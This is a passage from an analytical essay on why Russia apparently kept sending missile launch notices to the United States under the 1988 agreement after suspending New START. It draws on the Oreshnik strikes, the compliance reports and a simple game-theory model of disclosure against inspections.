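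The American argument seems stronger, because Russia had an inspection procedure for checking the conversions and had chosen not to use it. But the two governments never resolved the dispute, and the convention is little help with a suspension that goes on for years. Caroline Zisette notes in *Treaties in Limbo* (Fordham International Law Journal) that the convention sets no limit on how long a suspension may last and does not say what follows when one disables the core of a treaty.

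The United States chose to describe each of its own refusals as a countermeasure rather than suspend the treaty. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful step that a state may take to make another state return to its obligations, and it must be proportionate and reversible. This approach let the United States withhold its data while insisting that New START still bound both sides.

Ryabkov argued on 30 March that the United States, which had not suspended the treaty, still owed Russia the data and had broken the treaty by withholding it. His complaint fails on either side's account of the law. If Russia's suspension was invalid, the United States could withhold the data as a countermeasure. If it was valid, it released both countries from their obligations to each other, so the United States no longer owed the data.

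### Why the launch notices could continue

The dispute was only about New START. A material breach of one treaty is a ground for suspending that treaty, so the 1988 agreement would have remained in force even if Russia had been entirely right about the converted bombers. The State Department's 2024 compliance report describes the 1988 and 1989 agreements as remaining in force "independent of New START".

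The 1988 agreement also has its own termination clause, which requires 12 months' notice. If Russia had given that notice on the day of Putin's speech, it would still have had to send launch notifications until February 2024.

Russia's argument about changed circumstances would also have been much weaker for the 1988 agreement. New START's preamble describes a new relationship built on trust, and Moscow could at least claim that this relationship had gone. The 1988 preamble, in the text posted by the Federation of American Scientists, refers to reducing the risk of nuclear war from "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". Those dangers grow when relations are bad, so hostility is a poor reason for ending an agreement meant to guard against them.

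Russia could have split the obligations without relying on a separate agreement. The Vienna Convention allows a state to suspend part of a treaty, so Russia could have tried to suspend the inspections and keep New START's clause on launch notices in force. It could also have suspended the whole treaty and promised to send the notices voluntarily, as it did with the limits. Either way, the notices would have lost their treaty basis when New START expired in February 2026.

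In 1988, negotiators moved the launch notices from the START draft into a separate agreement, which made it simple for Russia to keep them in 2023. But either government could have given notice to leave that agreement at any time.

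## Has Russia gone on sending the notices?

Neither government has left the 1988 agreement, and Russia has probably gone on sending launch notices under it, but the public evidence is mostly indirect. To check Russia's record properly, an outsider would need a list of every Russian ICBM and SLBM launch and a list of every notice, with the time it arrived. Russian announcements and news reports supply much of the launch list, but nobody outside the two governments has the list of notices, because the 1987 agreement that created the risk reduction centres keeps their messages confidential.

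The US government could quickly tell if Russia had launched a missile without notice, because its satellites detect the launches and its centre in Washington receives the notices. Outsiders have to rely on what the two governments choose to disclose, and on guessing whether the US government would complain if the notices stopped.

### The American compliance reports

In its annual report to Congress on compliance with arms control agreements, published in April 2025 and covering 2024, the U.S. State Department says that the United States still sends Russia launch notices under the 1988 agreement and notices of bomber exercises under the 1989 one. This statement is in the chapter on U.S. compliance and doesn't cover whether Russia still sends notices to the United States.

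The main evidence that Russia kept sending notices is that the department did not publicly accuse it of stopping. The report has chapters on Russia's record on biological weapons and on the Vienna Document, a set of European rules on military transparency, but none on the 1988 agreement. The department can include a complaint without proof, because it has a separate category, "compliance concerns", for cases where the facts or the law are uncertain. If Russia had stopped sending notices in 2024, the department could easily have written a chapter about it. However, the department warns that some findings may appear only in secret annexes.

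Another report from that January, the U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), says that on 28 February 2023 Russia stopped sending any of the notifications New START required, which included launch notices. But this finding concerns only Russia's duties under New START, not whether Russia kept sending the same information under the 1988 agreement, as Ryabkov had promised.

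The New START report is more useful for showing how readily the department complained. Besides listing Russia's open refusals to meet its obligations, the department wrote that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, though it could not confirm this. If it was willing to publish that suspicion, it would probably also have mentioned missing launch notices, which would have been much easier to prove.

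Russia also had opportunities to complain. The United States test-launched three Minuteman III missiles in 2024, according to the same report, and each launch required a notice to Moscow. When Washington withheld its New START data in 2023, Ryabkov quickly accused it of breaking the treaty, but Russian officials don't seem to have made any similar complaint about launch notices.

Both American reports stop at the end of 2024. By then the two governments had publicly confirmed one Russian notice, though it was for a missile that the 1988 agreement does not cover.

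### The Oreshnik strike of November 2024

On the morning of 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, from the Kapustin Yar test range at an aerospace plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile did not carry a nuclear warhead. In a video address that day, Putin described the launch as both a test and a response to Ukrainian attacks inside Russia with American ATACMS and French-British Storm Shadow missiles, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro*.

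American officers could easily have misjudged this launch at first, because they could not have been sure straight away how far the missile would fly. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) recounts that the Pentagon called the Oreshnik an intermediate-range missile based on a Russian ICBM, the RS-26 Rubezh. It was launched in the middle of a war from Kapustin Yar, where Russia also tests ICBMs, as it did in April 2023.

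But Russia had told the United States about the launch in advance. Sabrina Singh, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the same day that the United States was "pre-notified briefly before the launch through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*. An unnamed American official told Reuters the same thing. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said Moscow had sent the notice 30 minutes before the launch. Only the Russian side gave that figure, but it is consistent with Singh's "briefly".

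If the 1988 agreement had applied to the Oreshnik, a 30-minute warning would have breached its 24-hour minimum.

The Kremlin's explanation shifted within three days. On 21 November Peskov called the message an "automatic notification", as if no one had to decide to send it. On 24 November he told a television host that no document obliged Russia to warn the Americans about an intermediate-range missile, and that the warning was "simply a responsible move", according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. He also said that an "automatic warning system" tracks the Oreshnik because it is a ballistic missile. He may have meant the Russian centre's procedure for sending notices, or the sensors that would have detected the launch anyway.

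Both versions could be true if Russia has a standing rule to announce intermediate-range launches. The message would then have been automatic, with the decision to send it made earlier, when someone wrote the rule. The timing makes this less likely, because ordinary notices go out at least a day ahead and Russia would need a special rule for strikes. It seems more plausible that someone in Moscow decided to warn Washington about this particular launch, and that Peskov first played the decision down and then took credit for it.

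Half an hour was probably enough for the notice to be useful, since the watch officers in Washington can pass on an urgent message by telephone. It also left very little time for the United States to warn Kyiv or for Ukraine to act on a warning.

Singh said the United States had not changed its nuclear posture. A notice is meant to produce this kind of calm response, but there is no evidence that this one did. Even without it, American sensors would soon have shown a single missile coming down on Dnipro.

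The episode shows that the line between the centres still worked 21 months after Russia suspended New START, and that Russia was willing to use it at a very tense moment. A government that volunteers this notice would probably also send the ones it is required to send. But Russia had a stronger reason to announce this strike than a routine test flight to Kamchatka, because American officers were much more likely to misread a live strike in a war. The Oreshnik notice is therefore only moderate evidence that Russia was also announcing its tests.

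### The Oreshnik launches of 2026

Russia used the Oreshnik again on the night of 8 January 2026, against the western Ukrainian city of Lviv. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, puts the distance from Kapustin Yar at about 1,448 kilometres, which the missile would cover in about seven minutes at its reported speed of 13,000 kilometres an hour. Lviv is close to the Polish border, so a missile heading there from the east is also heading towards NATO territory. A notice would have been at least as useful as in 2024, but FDD's Long War Journal reported the next day that it was unclear whether Moscow had sent one.

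There is one circumstantial clue that Russia gave notice. On 8 January the American embassy in Kyiv warned of a possible significant attack "over the next several days" and told Americans to find out where their shelters were. Euromaidan Press' *US Embassy warned of “significant attack” hours before Russia hit Kyiv* (2026) raises the question of what Washington knew. But the embassy could have issued the warning without a Russian notice. The Oreshnik was part of a large combined attack on several cities, and American intelligence may have seen the preparations. The warning also covered several days, unlike the half-hour notice of 2024.

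No Pentagon spokesperson is known to have confirmed a notice this time, whereas Singh confirmed the earlier one. The US government said little about the strike in general, so the lack of confirmation isn't good evidence that Russia failed to send a notice. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU officials left scrambling in wake of US silence* (2026) describes European officials struggling to respond without a clear American reaction.

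*Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026) dates the third strike to 24 May 2026, when a missile hit Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv. It is also unclear whether Russia announced that strike.

Radio Svoboda's *СМИ* describes a more specific report from June. Two Ukrainian news outlets, citing a source, wrote that Russia had warned the United States of a possible Oreshnik strike between 11 and 14 June, and that the Americans had passed the warning to Kyiv. On 12 June the Ukrainian air force said an intermediate-range launch from Kapustin Yar was highly likely within a day. The American embassy had not issued an official warning when the story appeared.

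The reported dates, 11 to 14 June, span exactly four days, which is how long a notice under the 1988 agreement is valid. If the story is true, Russia may have used the standard form for a missile that the agreement doesn't cover, and given much more warning than in 2024. But the four-day match could easily be a coincidence, and the story depends on an unnamed source.

The strike didn't happen, since Mukhina still counted only three in September. This doesn't disprove the report, because the 1988 rules don't require a country that cancels a launch to send another message. Russia could expect Washington to pass such a warning on, so it could also frighten Ukrainians without using a missile by announcing a strike and then not carrying it out. Nothing public shows that Russia intended this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat every notice as a gesture of restraint.

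### After New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. In its statement on the expiry, the Russian Foreign Ministry said both countries were free of obligations "in the context of the Treaty". It did not mention the 1988 agreement.

The omission made no legal difference, because the 1988 agreement was still in force. But in February 2023 the ministry had announced the launch notices and the numerical limits together, as the two things Russia would keep. The promise about the limits expired with the treaty, so an observer could reasonably wonder whether Russia thought its promise about the notices had expired too.

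Unlike the launch notices, which needed no new deal, the limits now depend on informal restraint. Russia told its parliament that it would hold its forces steady for the time being if the United States did too. According to one media report, negotiators discussed a gentleman's agreement in Abu Dhabi on the day the treaty expired. But *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff) reports that Yeaw, a State Department arms control official, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement. Six months after the treaty expired, the two sides were no closer to a deal. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to extend the limits and Washington had declined to hold talks.

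The Foreign Ministry was clearer about the notices on 22 August 2026, when TASS asked it about an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for at least 24 hours' warning of launches. The ministry called the appeal muddled and legally baseless, and said it was not aimed at Russia. It said Russia takes part in the Hague Code of Conduct and several bilateral arrangements for exchanging notices, and passes on data under them reciprocally, including to Washington (Life.ru's *МИД России назвал несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026)). RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports the reply more briefly.

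These reports all go back to one reply to TASS, so they count as a single piece of evidence. The ministry was dismissing criticism and had an obvious interest in looking compliant. As Life.ru reports the reply, the ministry named the Hague Code but not the 1988 agreement, and gave no figures or example of a notice. The United States also belongs to the Hague Code, so the ministry could have meant only notices sent under the code. That seems unlikely, because Russian officials have also repeated their commitment to bilateral launch notification with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated in November.

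In one respect, the August statement is better evidence than most government assurances, because it concerns messages that Washington would have received. If Russia had stopped sending them, American officials would have known at once that the statement was false and could have said so while 40 other countries were paying attention. Russia's assurances about its warheads carried no such risk. In December 2024 it repeated that it would keep to New START's limits, but it refused to discuss American doubts or provide information that might settle them, according to the U.S. Department of State.

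Since New START expired, Russia has tested several missiles whose flights required a notice under the 1988 agreement. On 12 May 2026 it announced a successful flight of the Sarmat, a new ICBM, from Plesetsk to the Kura test range on Kamchatka. This was the missile's first known success since April 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). Russia reportedly fired another ICBM, a Yars, along the same route during exercises in mid-May.

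The next announced ICBM test came on 28 August, six days after the ministry's statement. Soldiers drove mobile launchers to a remote area at Plesetsk and fired a missile at Kura, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Conducts Mobile ICBM Test* (2026). The Defence Ministry released a video but didn't identify the missile.

This launch would be a good test of the August statement, but only the two governments can check whether Russia sent a notice. The Moscow Times' article doesn't mention one, but it probably wouldn't have even if Russia had notified Washington. The notice would have gone out confidentially at least a day before the flight, and the Defence Ministry had no need to mention it afterwards.

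### How much the lack of complaints proves

Since March 2023, neither government appears to have publicly accused the other of failing to send a launch notice. Confidentiality doesn't fully explain this, because both governments disclosed the Oreshnik notice on the day of the strike. The confidentiality rule also wouldn't clearly stop Washington from complaining about a notice that never arrived, since there would be no message to keep confidential.

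American officials do complain about poor notice in other cases. China reportedly gave the United States little warning before it tested a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The following month, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, an appeal posted by Finland's Foreign Ministry, criticised recent missile tests in the Pacific, whereas Russia's tests from Plesetsk end on land, on Kamchatka.

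Washington might still keep a Russian lapse quiet. The 1988 agreement lets the two countries consult about problems, so American diplomats could raise a late notice in private to avoid damaging a channel they value. They might also want to protect planned talks, such as the dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders announced when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The lack of complaints in 2023 and 2024, when the State Department was publicly listing Russia's breaches of New START, is stronger evidence that Russia was sending the notices than the lack of complaints in 2026.

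A lack of public complaints from Washington would also be stronger evidence against a complete stop than against a few late notices. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance Washington would complain publicly if Russia stopped sending notices altogether, but only a 10% chance if Russia sent a few of them late. Someone who initially thought full compliance and a complete stop equally likely should, after hearing no complaint, lower the chance of a complete stop from 50% to about 17%. If the two possibilities were instead full compliance and a few late notices, the chance of late notices should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

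Russia has probably not stopped sending the notices altogether, but it is much less certain that every notice has arrived 24 hours ahead. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the impact areas in the notices have become too large to be of much use to a radar officer.

The two governments could answer part of the question by publishing the number of notices, without releasing the notices themselves. The American centre's published breakdown of its messages has no separate figure for the 1988 agreement, but Congress could ask for one, perhaps in H.R. 8086, a bill that would give the centre a basis in law. If Russia sent fewer notices than it launched missiles, it probably failed to announce some launches, although one notice may cover several. A higher number of notices could just mean that it cancelled some tests. The total would not show how early each notice arrived.

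## Why would a state keep sending launch notices after ending inspections?

Russia turned away American inspectors from August 2022 until New START expired, yet it has probably kept announcing its missile launches. The most likely reason is that a launch notice helps the country that sends it and reveals very little, whereas an inspection can reveal a lot and mostly helps the inspecting country. A small model makes this reasoning easier to check, but its numbers are invented for illustration because nobody has measured what either government gains or loses from a notice.

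### A model with three numbers

Imagine two rival states that each decide, once a year, whether to disclose something to the other. It could be the time and place of their missile tests, or the inside of a missile base. Three numbers describe what the disclosure is worth to each of them:

- *a* is the sender's benefit, which a state gets from its own disclosure whether or not the other side makes one. For a launch notice, it is mainly the lower risk that the other side mistakes a test for an attack.
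- *b* is the benefit of receiving the other side's disclosure.
- *c* is the disclosure cost: the secrets, military advantage or standing at home that a state loses by revealing something.

One state's payoff for the year then depends on what both of them do:

| | Other side discloses | Other side does not |
|---|---|---|
| State discloses | a + b − c | a − c |
| State does not | b | 0 |

In either column, disclosing changes the state's payoff by a − c. So if a is greater than c, the state should disclose no matter what it expects its rival to do, even if it knows the rival has stopped for good.

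If c is bigger than a, each state does better this year by keeping quiet, although both may prefer a world where both disclose to one where neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can still survive if the two states expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each discloses until the other first fails to, then stops permanently.

How well this threat works depends on how much a state cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now. A state that doubts the arrangement will last until next year has a lower δ.

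A state that always discloses, and whose rival does too, receives a + b − c every year. The total value of this is

(a + b − c) + δ(a + b − c) + δ²(a + b − c) + … = (a + b − c) / (1 − δ).

A state that lapses receives b once, because its rival has still disclosed that year, and then nothing. Disclosing is therefore at least as good as lapsing when

(a + b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives a + b − c ≥ b − δb. Taking b from both sides and rearranging gives δb ≥ c − a, or

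δ ≥ (c − a) / b.

The top of the fraction is what a state saves each year by not sending launch notices, and the bottom is what it loses each year once its rival retaliates. If the fraction is above 1, even a perfectly patient state will stop sending them.

| Disclosure | a | b | c | δ must be at least | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch notice | 3 | 3 | 1 | No minimum | Continues even with no future |
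| Inspections before the war | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 0.58 | Continue if both sides are fairly patient |
| Inspections during the war | 0.5 | 6 | 7 | 1.08 | End |

With these numbers, sending launch notices is worth 2 a year to the sender even if nobody replies. Before the war, inspections are worth 2.5 a year to each side, but only if each expects the other to retaliate for a refusal. During the war they are worth −0.5, so the state would rather have no inspections on either side, and the threat to end them no longer deters it from refusing.

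I chose numbers that fit the story, so it matters how far they can move.

The launch notice has a wide margin. If American officers would hardly ever misread a single test, a might be only 0.5, but δ would still need to be no more than about 0.17. Inspections have a much smaller margin. With c at 4, they fail if b drops below 3.5. Moscow's complaint that visa and travel rules kept its inspectors at home can be read as a claim that b had fallen that far. If the complaint was true, which Washington denied, Russia would have been opening its bases for very little in return.

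New START's fixed end date also made inspections harder to sustain. The Russian Foreign Ministry described the 2021 extension as a one-time option in its statement on the treaty's expiry, so by early 2023 the treaty had less than three years left. Bugos wrote that the odds of a successor treaty had been poor for years, even before the invasion of Ukraine. A state that expects inspections to end soon anyway has less to lose by ending them now. The end date matters much less for a launch notice, which benefits its sender the same day.

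### Why notices are cheap and inspections are not

The other side's satellites would see the launch anyway, so a notice gives it only advance knowledge of the date and impact area. A rival can use this to move ships and aircraft into place to watch the flight, although the sender can declare a larger area to make this harder.

A state probably benefits more from sending launch notices during a war, when officers on the other side are more likely to believe that an attack has begun. So a breakdown in relations can give a state more reason to send notices even as it makes the state less willing to host inspections.

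An inspection reveals much more than a launch notice, and by 2023 the United States, which would have sent the inspectors, was arming Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry called Ukraine's attacks on Russian bases an American attempt to probe the defences of sites covered by the treaty, according to TASS's *US been violating New START key provisions for years*. Putin told parliament that he had put new land-based strategic systems on combat duty a week earlier, and asked whether the inspectors meant to poke their noses in there too. How risky inspections seemed to Moscow depended on what it feared an inspector might pass on, and that fear could be sincere even if the ministry's charge was false.

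Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a fuller model of this problem. A deal to limit weapons usually needs monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep to the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. The difficulty is worst when the thing to be checked is "colocated" with other secrets, as warheads are on a working missile base.

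Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The Iraqi office that had concealed those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him, at a time when the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Russia's refusal to allow inspections is similarly weak evidence that it was hiding extra warheads.

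Careful design can reduce the problem. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles made there. New START's covers for warheads served a similar purpose, but they did not hide the roads, guards and shelters that inspectors passed on the way.

Launch notices don't limit any weapon, so they aren't the kind of deal Coe and Vaynman model, but one of their results still applies. States can do without inspectors when each can see for itself whether the other is complying, and American satellites would detect an unannounced Russian launch.

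The risk of disclosing information doesn't explain everything Russia did. Russia also stopped sending the overall totals in its twice-yearly declarations, even though they revealed little that could help Ukraine hit a base and Russia had long shared them with the United States.

### Why have an agreement at all?

If each government gains more than it loses by sending launch notices, the two might seem not to need a treaty about them. In *After Hegemony*, Robert Keohane calls this situation harmony, where each state already does what the other wants by following its own interests. He distinguishes it from cooperation, where states have to adjust their behaviour to suit each other.

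But a notice benefits its sender only if it reaches people who understand it in time. Norway sent an adequate warning in 1995 and got almost no benefit from it. Before their notices can work, two states have to agree on a channel, a form and a deadline, which is a coordination problem. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) distinguishes such problems from collaboration problems, in which each side is tempted to cheat and states therefore need a way to monitor each other. A coordination agreement largely enforces itself, because states that have agreed on a common standard have little reason to depart from it.

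The risk reduction centres are a good example of coordination, because neither government could have gained by installing a fax machine that didn't match the other's. New START's inspections needed collaboration, because each side could gain by seeing the other's bases while closing its own. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised scholars for treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and showed that coordination problems can behave quite differently. Russia's choice in 2023 to suspend the treaty but keep sending launch notices fits this distinction fairly well.

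The idea that launch notices benefit the sender fits the history before 1988 less well. If the benefit were so clear, Moscow should have accepted Reagan's 1982 proposal at once or started sending notices without an agreement, as Washington also could have.

Part of the answer may be that the centres did not exist yet, so a notice was worth less, but bargaining probably mattered more. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that most international problems, whatever game they resemble, involve bargaining over terms and then enforcing them. A state that cares a lot about the future is easier to hold to a deal, but it also has more reason to hold out for a better one. The Soviet Union may have wanted the notices and still thought it could get something in return for agreeing to them. The model leaves out this bargaining because it begins after the two sides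 have agreed on what to disclose.

### Was Russia withholding what Washington wanted most?

Russia may instead have been bargaining in 2023, cutting off the disclosures that the United States valued most so that it could restore them in exchange for concessions. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling: both rivals gain from a deal, but each wants the best possible terms, so one may give up those gains for a while to get better terms.

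If this was Russia's motive, it should have said what it wanted from Washington and offered to resume the treaty in return. It did both. Moscow tied the treaty's return to American policy on Ukraine, and the Russian Foreign Ministry said the decision could be reversed if Washington showed the political will for a general de-escalation. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, published at the time by the Polish Institute of International Affairs, also describes the suspension as an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine by threatening an arms race, one that would hurt Russia more than the United States.

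Leverage also explains why Russia stopped sending the totals, even though they took little effort to provide. The United States wanted them, so withholding them put some pressure on Washington. Russia lost the American data in return, which is one reason the Arms Control Association's *Putin’s Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START* could argue that the suspension harmed Russia's own security.

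The order of events fits the bargaining-chip account less well. Russia kept sending data and notifications for six months after it closed its bases to inspectors. If it had only wanted a bargaining chip, it would have had little reason to hand over the September declaration. It ended the most revealing disclosure (inspections) first and kept the least revealing one (launch notices) throughout, as one would expect if it cared how much each revealed.

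Launch notices are a poor bargaining chip. In the example above, stopping them would leave the United States worse off by 3 a year and Russia by 2, because American officers would have to interpret Russian tests without help. A government that wanted to frighten Washington might have accepted that loss, or even welcomed the extra danger. Russia had shown it was willing to use nuclear intimidation in 2022, when it announced a special regime for its nuclear forces. Its decision to keep sending the notices suggests that it did not want the risk of Americans misreading a test.

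Russia therefore seems to have had two motives. Fear of what inspectors might see explains reasonably well why it closed its bases to them, and a desire for leverage explains why it later stopped so much harmless cooperation. Neither gave it a good reason to stop the launch notices.

A less charitable explanation is that Russia had violations to hide. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Why Did Russia Suspend the New START Treaty?* argues that the evidence suggested Russia did not intend to abide by the treaty. Russia's behaviour is consistent with this explanation, since a state hiding violations would also refuse inspections and withhold its data but keep sending launch notices, which don't reveal how many warheads it has. The State Department judged that Russia probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023, which is evidence against a large violation but not against plans for one.

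### Appearances and routine

Russia also had an interest in looking responsible. Interfax's *Russia to continue to comply with New START's quantitative limitations* quotes the Foreign Ministry promising a "responsible approach" in the same statement in which it said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits and continue the launch notices. The message would have appealed to governments that disliked the suspension but didn't want to take Washington's side.

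A state that cares mainly about appearances should favour gestures that other countries can see, and it should mention them often. Russia promised publicly to send notices, but the notices themselves are confidential. When New START expired in February 2026, amid worldwide attention, the ministry again said that Russia would act responsibly, TASS reported, without mentioning the notices. It defended them in August after a reporter asked. Reputation may well have shaped the 2023 announcement, but it is a weak explanation for years of messages that almost nobody sees. In the model, any credit Russia earns adds to a.

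Routine can't explain why Russia stopped sending New START notifications but kept sending launch notices. The centre in Moscow had staff on every shift and a form for every launch, and officials tend to keep following their instructions, so the launch notices could have continued without anyone making much of a decision. But the same centre sent the New START notifications over the same line, and those stopped on a single day in February 2023.

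Routine also doesn't explain the Oreshnik notice, which no agreement required. Once a government has decided to keep sending notices, routine probably makes them last longer, because officials don't have to seek permission for each one and risk being refused when relations are bad.

### What the Russian case cannot settle

Russia may keep sending launch notices because doing so benefits it even without American notices in return. Or sending them may be a slight net disadvantage that Russia accepts to keep receiving American notices. We could tell these explanations apart only if the United States stopped sending its own, since Russia would continue in the first case and stop in the second. The United States has never stopped. When the ministry defended Russia's record in August 2026, it described the exchange as reciprocal.

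Russia's 2024 Oreshnik notice is the closest example of a unilateral notice. It suggests that, for this launch, the benefit to Russia of avoiding a misreading outweighed the drawbacks of giving notice. The same may not be true of a routine test, which American officers are less likely to misread.

### Does an agreement this easy achieve anything?

Critics of arms control argue that the launch notices survived because they require almost nothing of the states that send them. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, draws on the strategist Colin Gray's book *House of Cards* to ridicule the idea that hostile governments will limit the capabilities they think critical to their goals. The paper adds that the US government is often so keen to protect an agreement that it overlooks the other side's violations.

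Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a more careful version of the argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations. Chayes and Chayes concluded that most lapses came from unclear rules or lack of capacity, and that help and discussion would work better than threats.

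Downs and colleagues reply that governments choose their treaties and may avoid those they would be tempted to break. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and finds very few in either. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

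The paper therefore measures an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger punishments. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop them from breaking an agreement to cut tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

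The same thing happens in the model of disclosures. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state that refuses inspections before the war immediately gains 3.5. It loses only 2.25 in present value from one year of retaliation and about 4.3 from two, so the threat has to cover at least two years. No threat is needed for a launch notice if a is greater than c.

This is a good reason not to infer too much from Russia's record on the notices. Keeping an easy promise is little evidence that a government will keep a hard one, and Russia was breaking much harder ones at the time. The record also doesn't show that inspections would have lasted under their own agreement, as the launch notices did.

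But an agreement's depth is a poor measure of its value. Downs and colleagues accept that there is nothing inherently wrong with a modest agreement and that it may bring large benefits. A launch notice hardly affects the test itself, but it can change how a radar officer interprets the launch. The 1988 agreement also covered many tests that neither country previously had to announce.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow also required little of either government. The United States proposed it in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when earlier arms control talks had produced nothing (Stanley Center, 2020). The Soviet Union accepted the following April, and the two governments signed an agreement soon afterwards. They could probably agree so fast because neither had to give up a weapon.

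The benefit of launch notices depends on how dangerous an unannounced test would be, and the danger may be small if Podvig is right that Russia would not fire in response to a single missile. But even a small reduction in risk can be worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that unannounced tests would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, and that notices halve that chance. Notices would then save 5,000 lives a year on average, and they require only some paperwork and a day's warning.

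The critics have a stronger case when a government treats the notices as a substitute for inspections and data, because Washington could not have used launch notices, however many it received, to count the warheads on Russia's missiles.

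## Do other notification and disclosure arrangements fit the pattern?

An explanation drawn from Russia's launch notices will fit those notices, so it needs testing on other cases. If notices last because they are a small burden and help the sender, then such notices should rarely stop, and disclosures that reveal a lot should rarely survive a breakdown in relations. Some cases seem not to fit. Russia has stopped sending another kind of launch notice, China gives very short warning of its tests, and Russia kept to New START's limits for three years, although capping its arsenal was a bigger sacrifice than sending any notice.

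### Russia's notices under the Hague Code

States that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct promise to notify one another before launching a ballistic missile or a space rocket. A notice gives the general class of missile or rocket, the planned launch window, the launch area and the direction of flight. The code is not legally binding and sets no minimum warning time.

Russia began sending these notices in 2004, according to Alberque and colleagues. The United States had also subscribed but sent none, because it wanted a wider notification deal with Russia to take effect first. Russia stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. The 1988 notices seem to have continued throughout, with no reported disruption.

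Russia stopped sending notices after four years without American notices in return, which contradicts the simplest version of the model. In that version, a state that gains more from its own notices than it loses should keep sending them whatever its rival does.

Russia probably stopped sending Hague Code notices because they added very little. Washington already received notice of every Russian ICBM and SLBM launch under the 1988 agreement, and a second message about the same flight would hardly make American officers less likely to misread it. Most other subscribers have no satellites that could detect the launch and no nuclear missiles to fire back. Britain and France have nuclear missiles, but they keep them on submarines that are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they have less need to decide quickly whether to fire back. Since Russia gained so little from sending the notices,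 even a faint hope of putting pressure on Washington could have been enough to make it stop. The halt did remove some information, because the code also covers space launches and shorter-range missiles.

The United States began sending notices under the code in 2010 to encourage Russia to do the same. The Russian Foreign Ministry now says Russia takes part.

In October 2015 the American and Russian militaries agreed on rules to keep their aircraft from colliding over Syria. Russia suspended the agreement in June 2017, and the two sides resumed using it soon afterwards, as Alberque and colleagues recount. Duplication can't explain the suspension, because Russia was giving up something it needed: its pilots had as much to lose from a collision as American ones. The quick return suggests that Russia could not keep up the protest for long. Still, the episode shows that Russia will sometimes interrupt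 a useful safety arrangement to make a point. If it had interrupted the 1988 notices for a few weeks, outsiders might never have found out.

### China's submarine missile test of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, according to MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026). Taiwanese sources said it landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. China had warned several governments beforehand, and a defence ministry spokesperson cited in Xinhua's *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026) called this a sign of openness.

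Two days later, an American official said the notice had come "only a few hours before the launch" and lacked detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). On 11 August, the American representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva said that China had given at most two hours' notice and had not told every country concerned (CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026)).

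At the same meeting, the United States and 40 other countries appealed for at least 24 hours' warning of every ICBM, SLBM and space launch. In the text posted by Norway's mission in Geneva, they ask for the same information that a Hague Code notice contains. The 1988 agreement sets a 24-hour minimum but the code doesn't, so they were asking China for more than subscribers to the code have promised one another.

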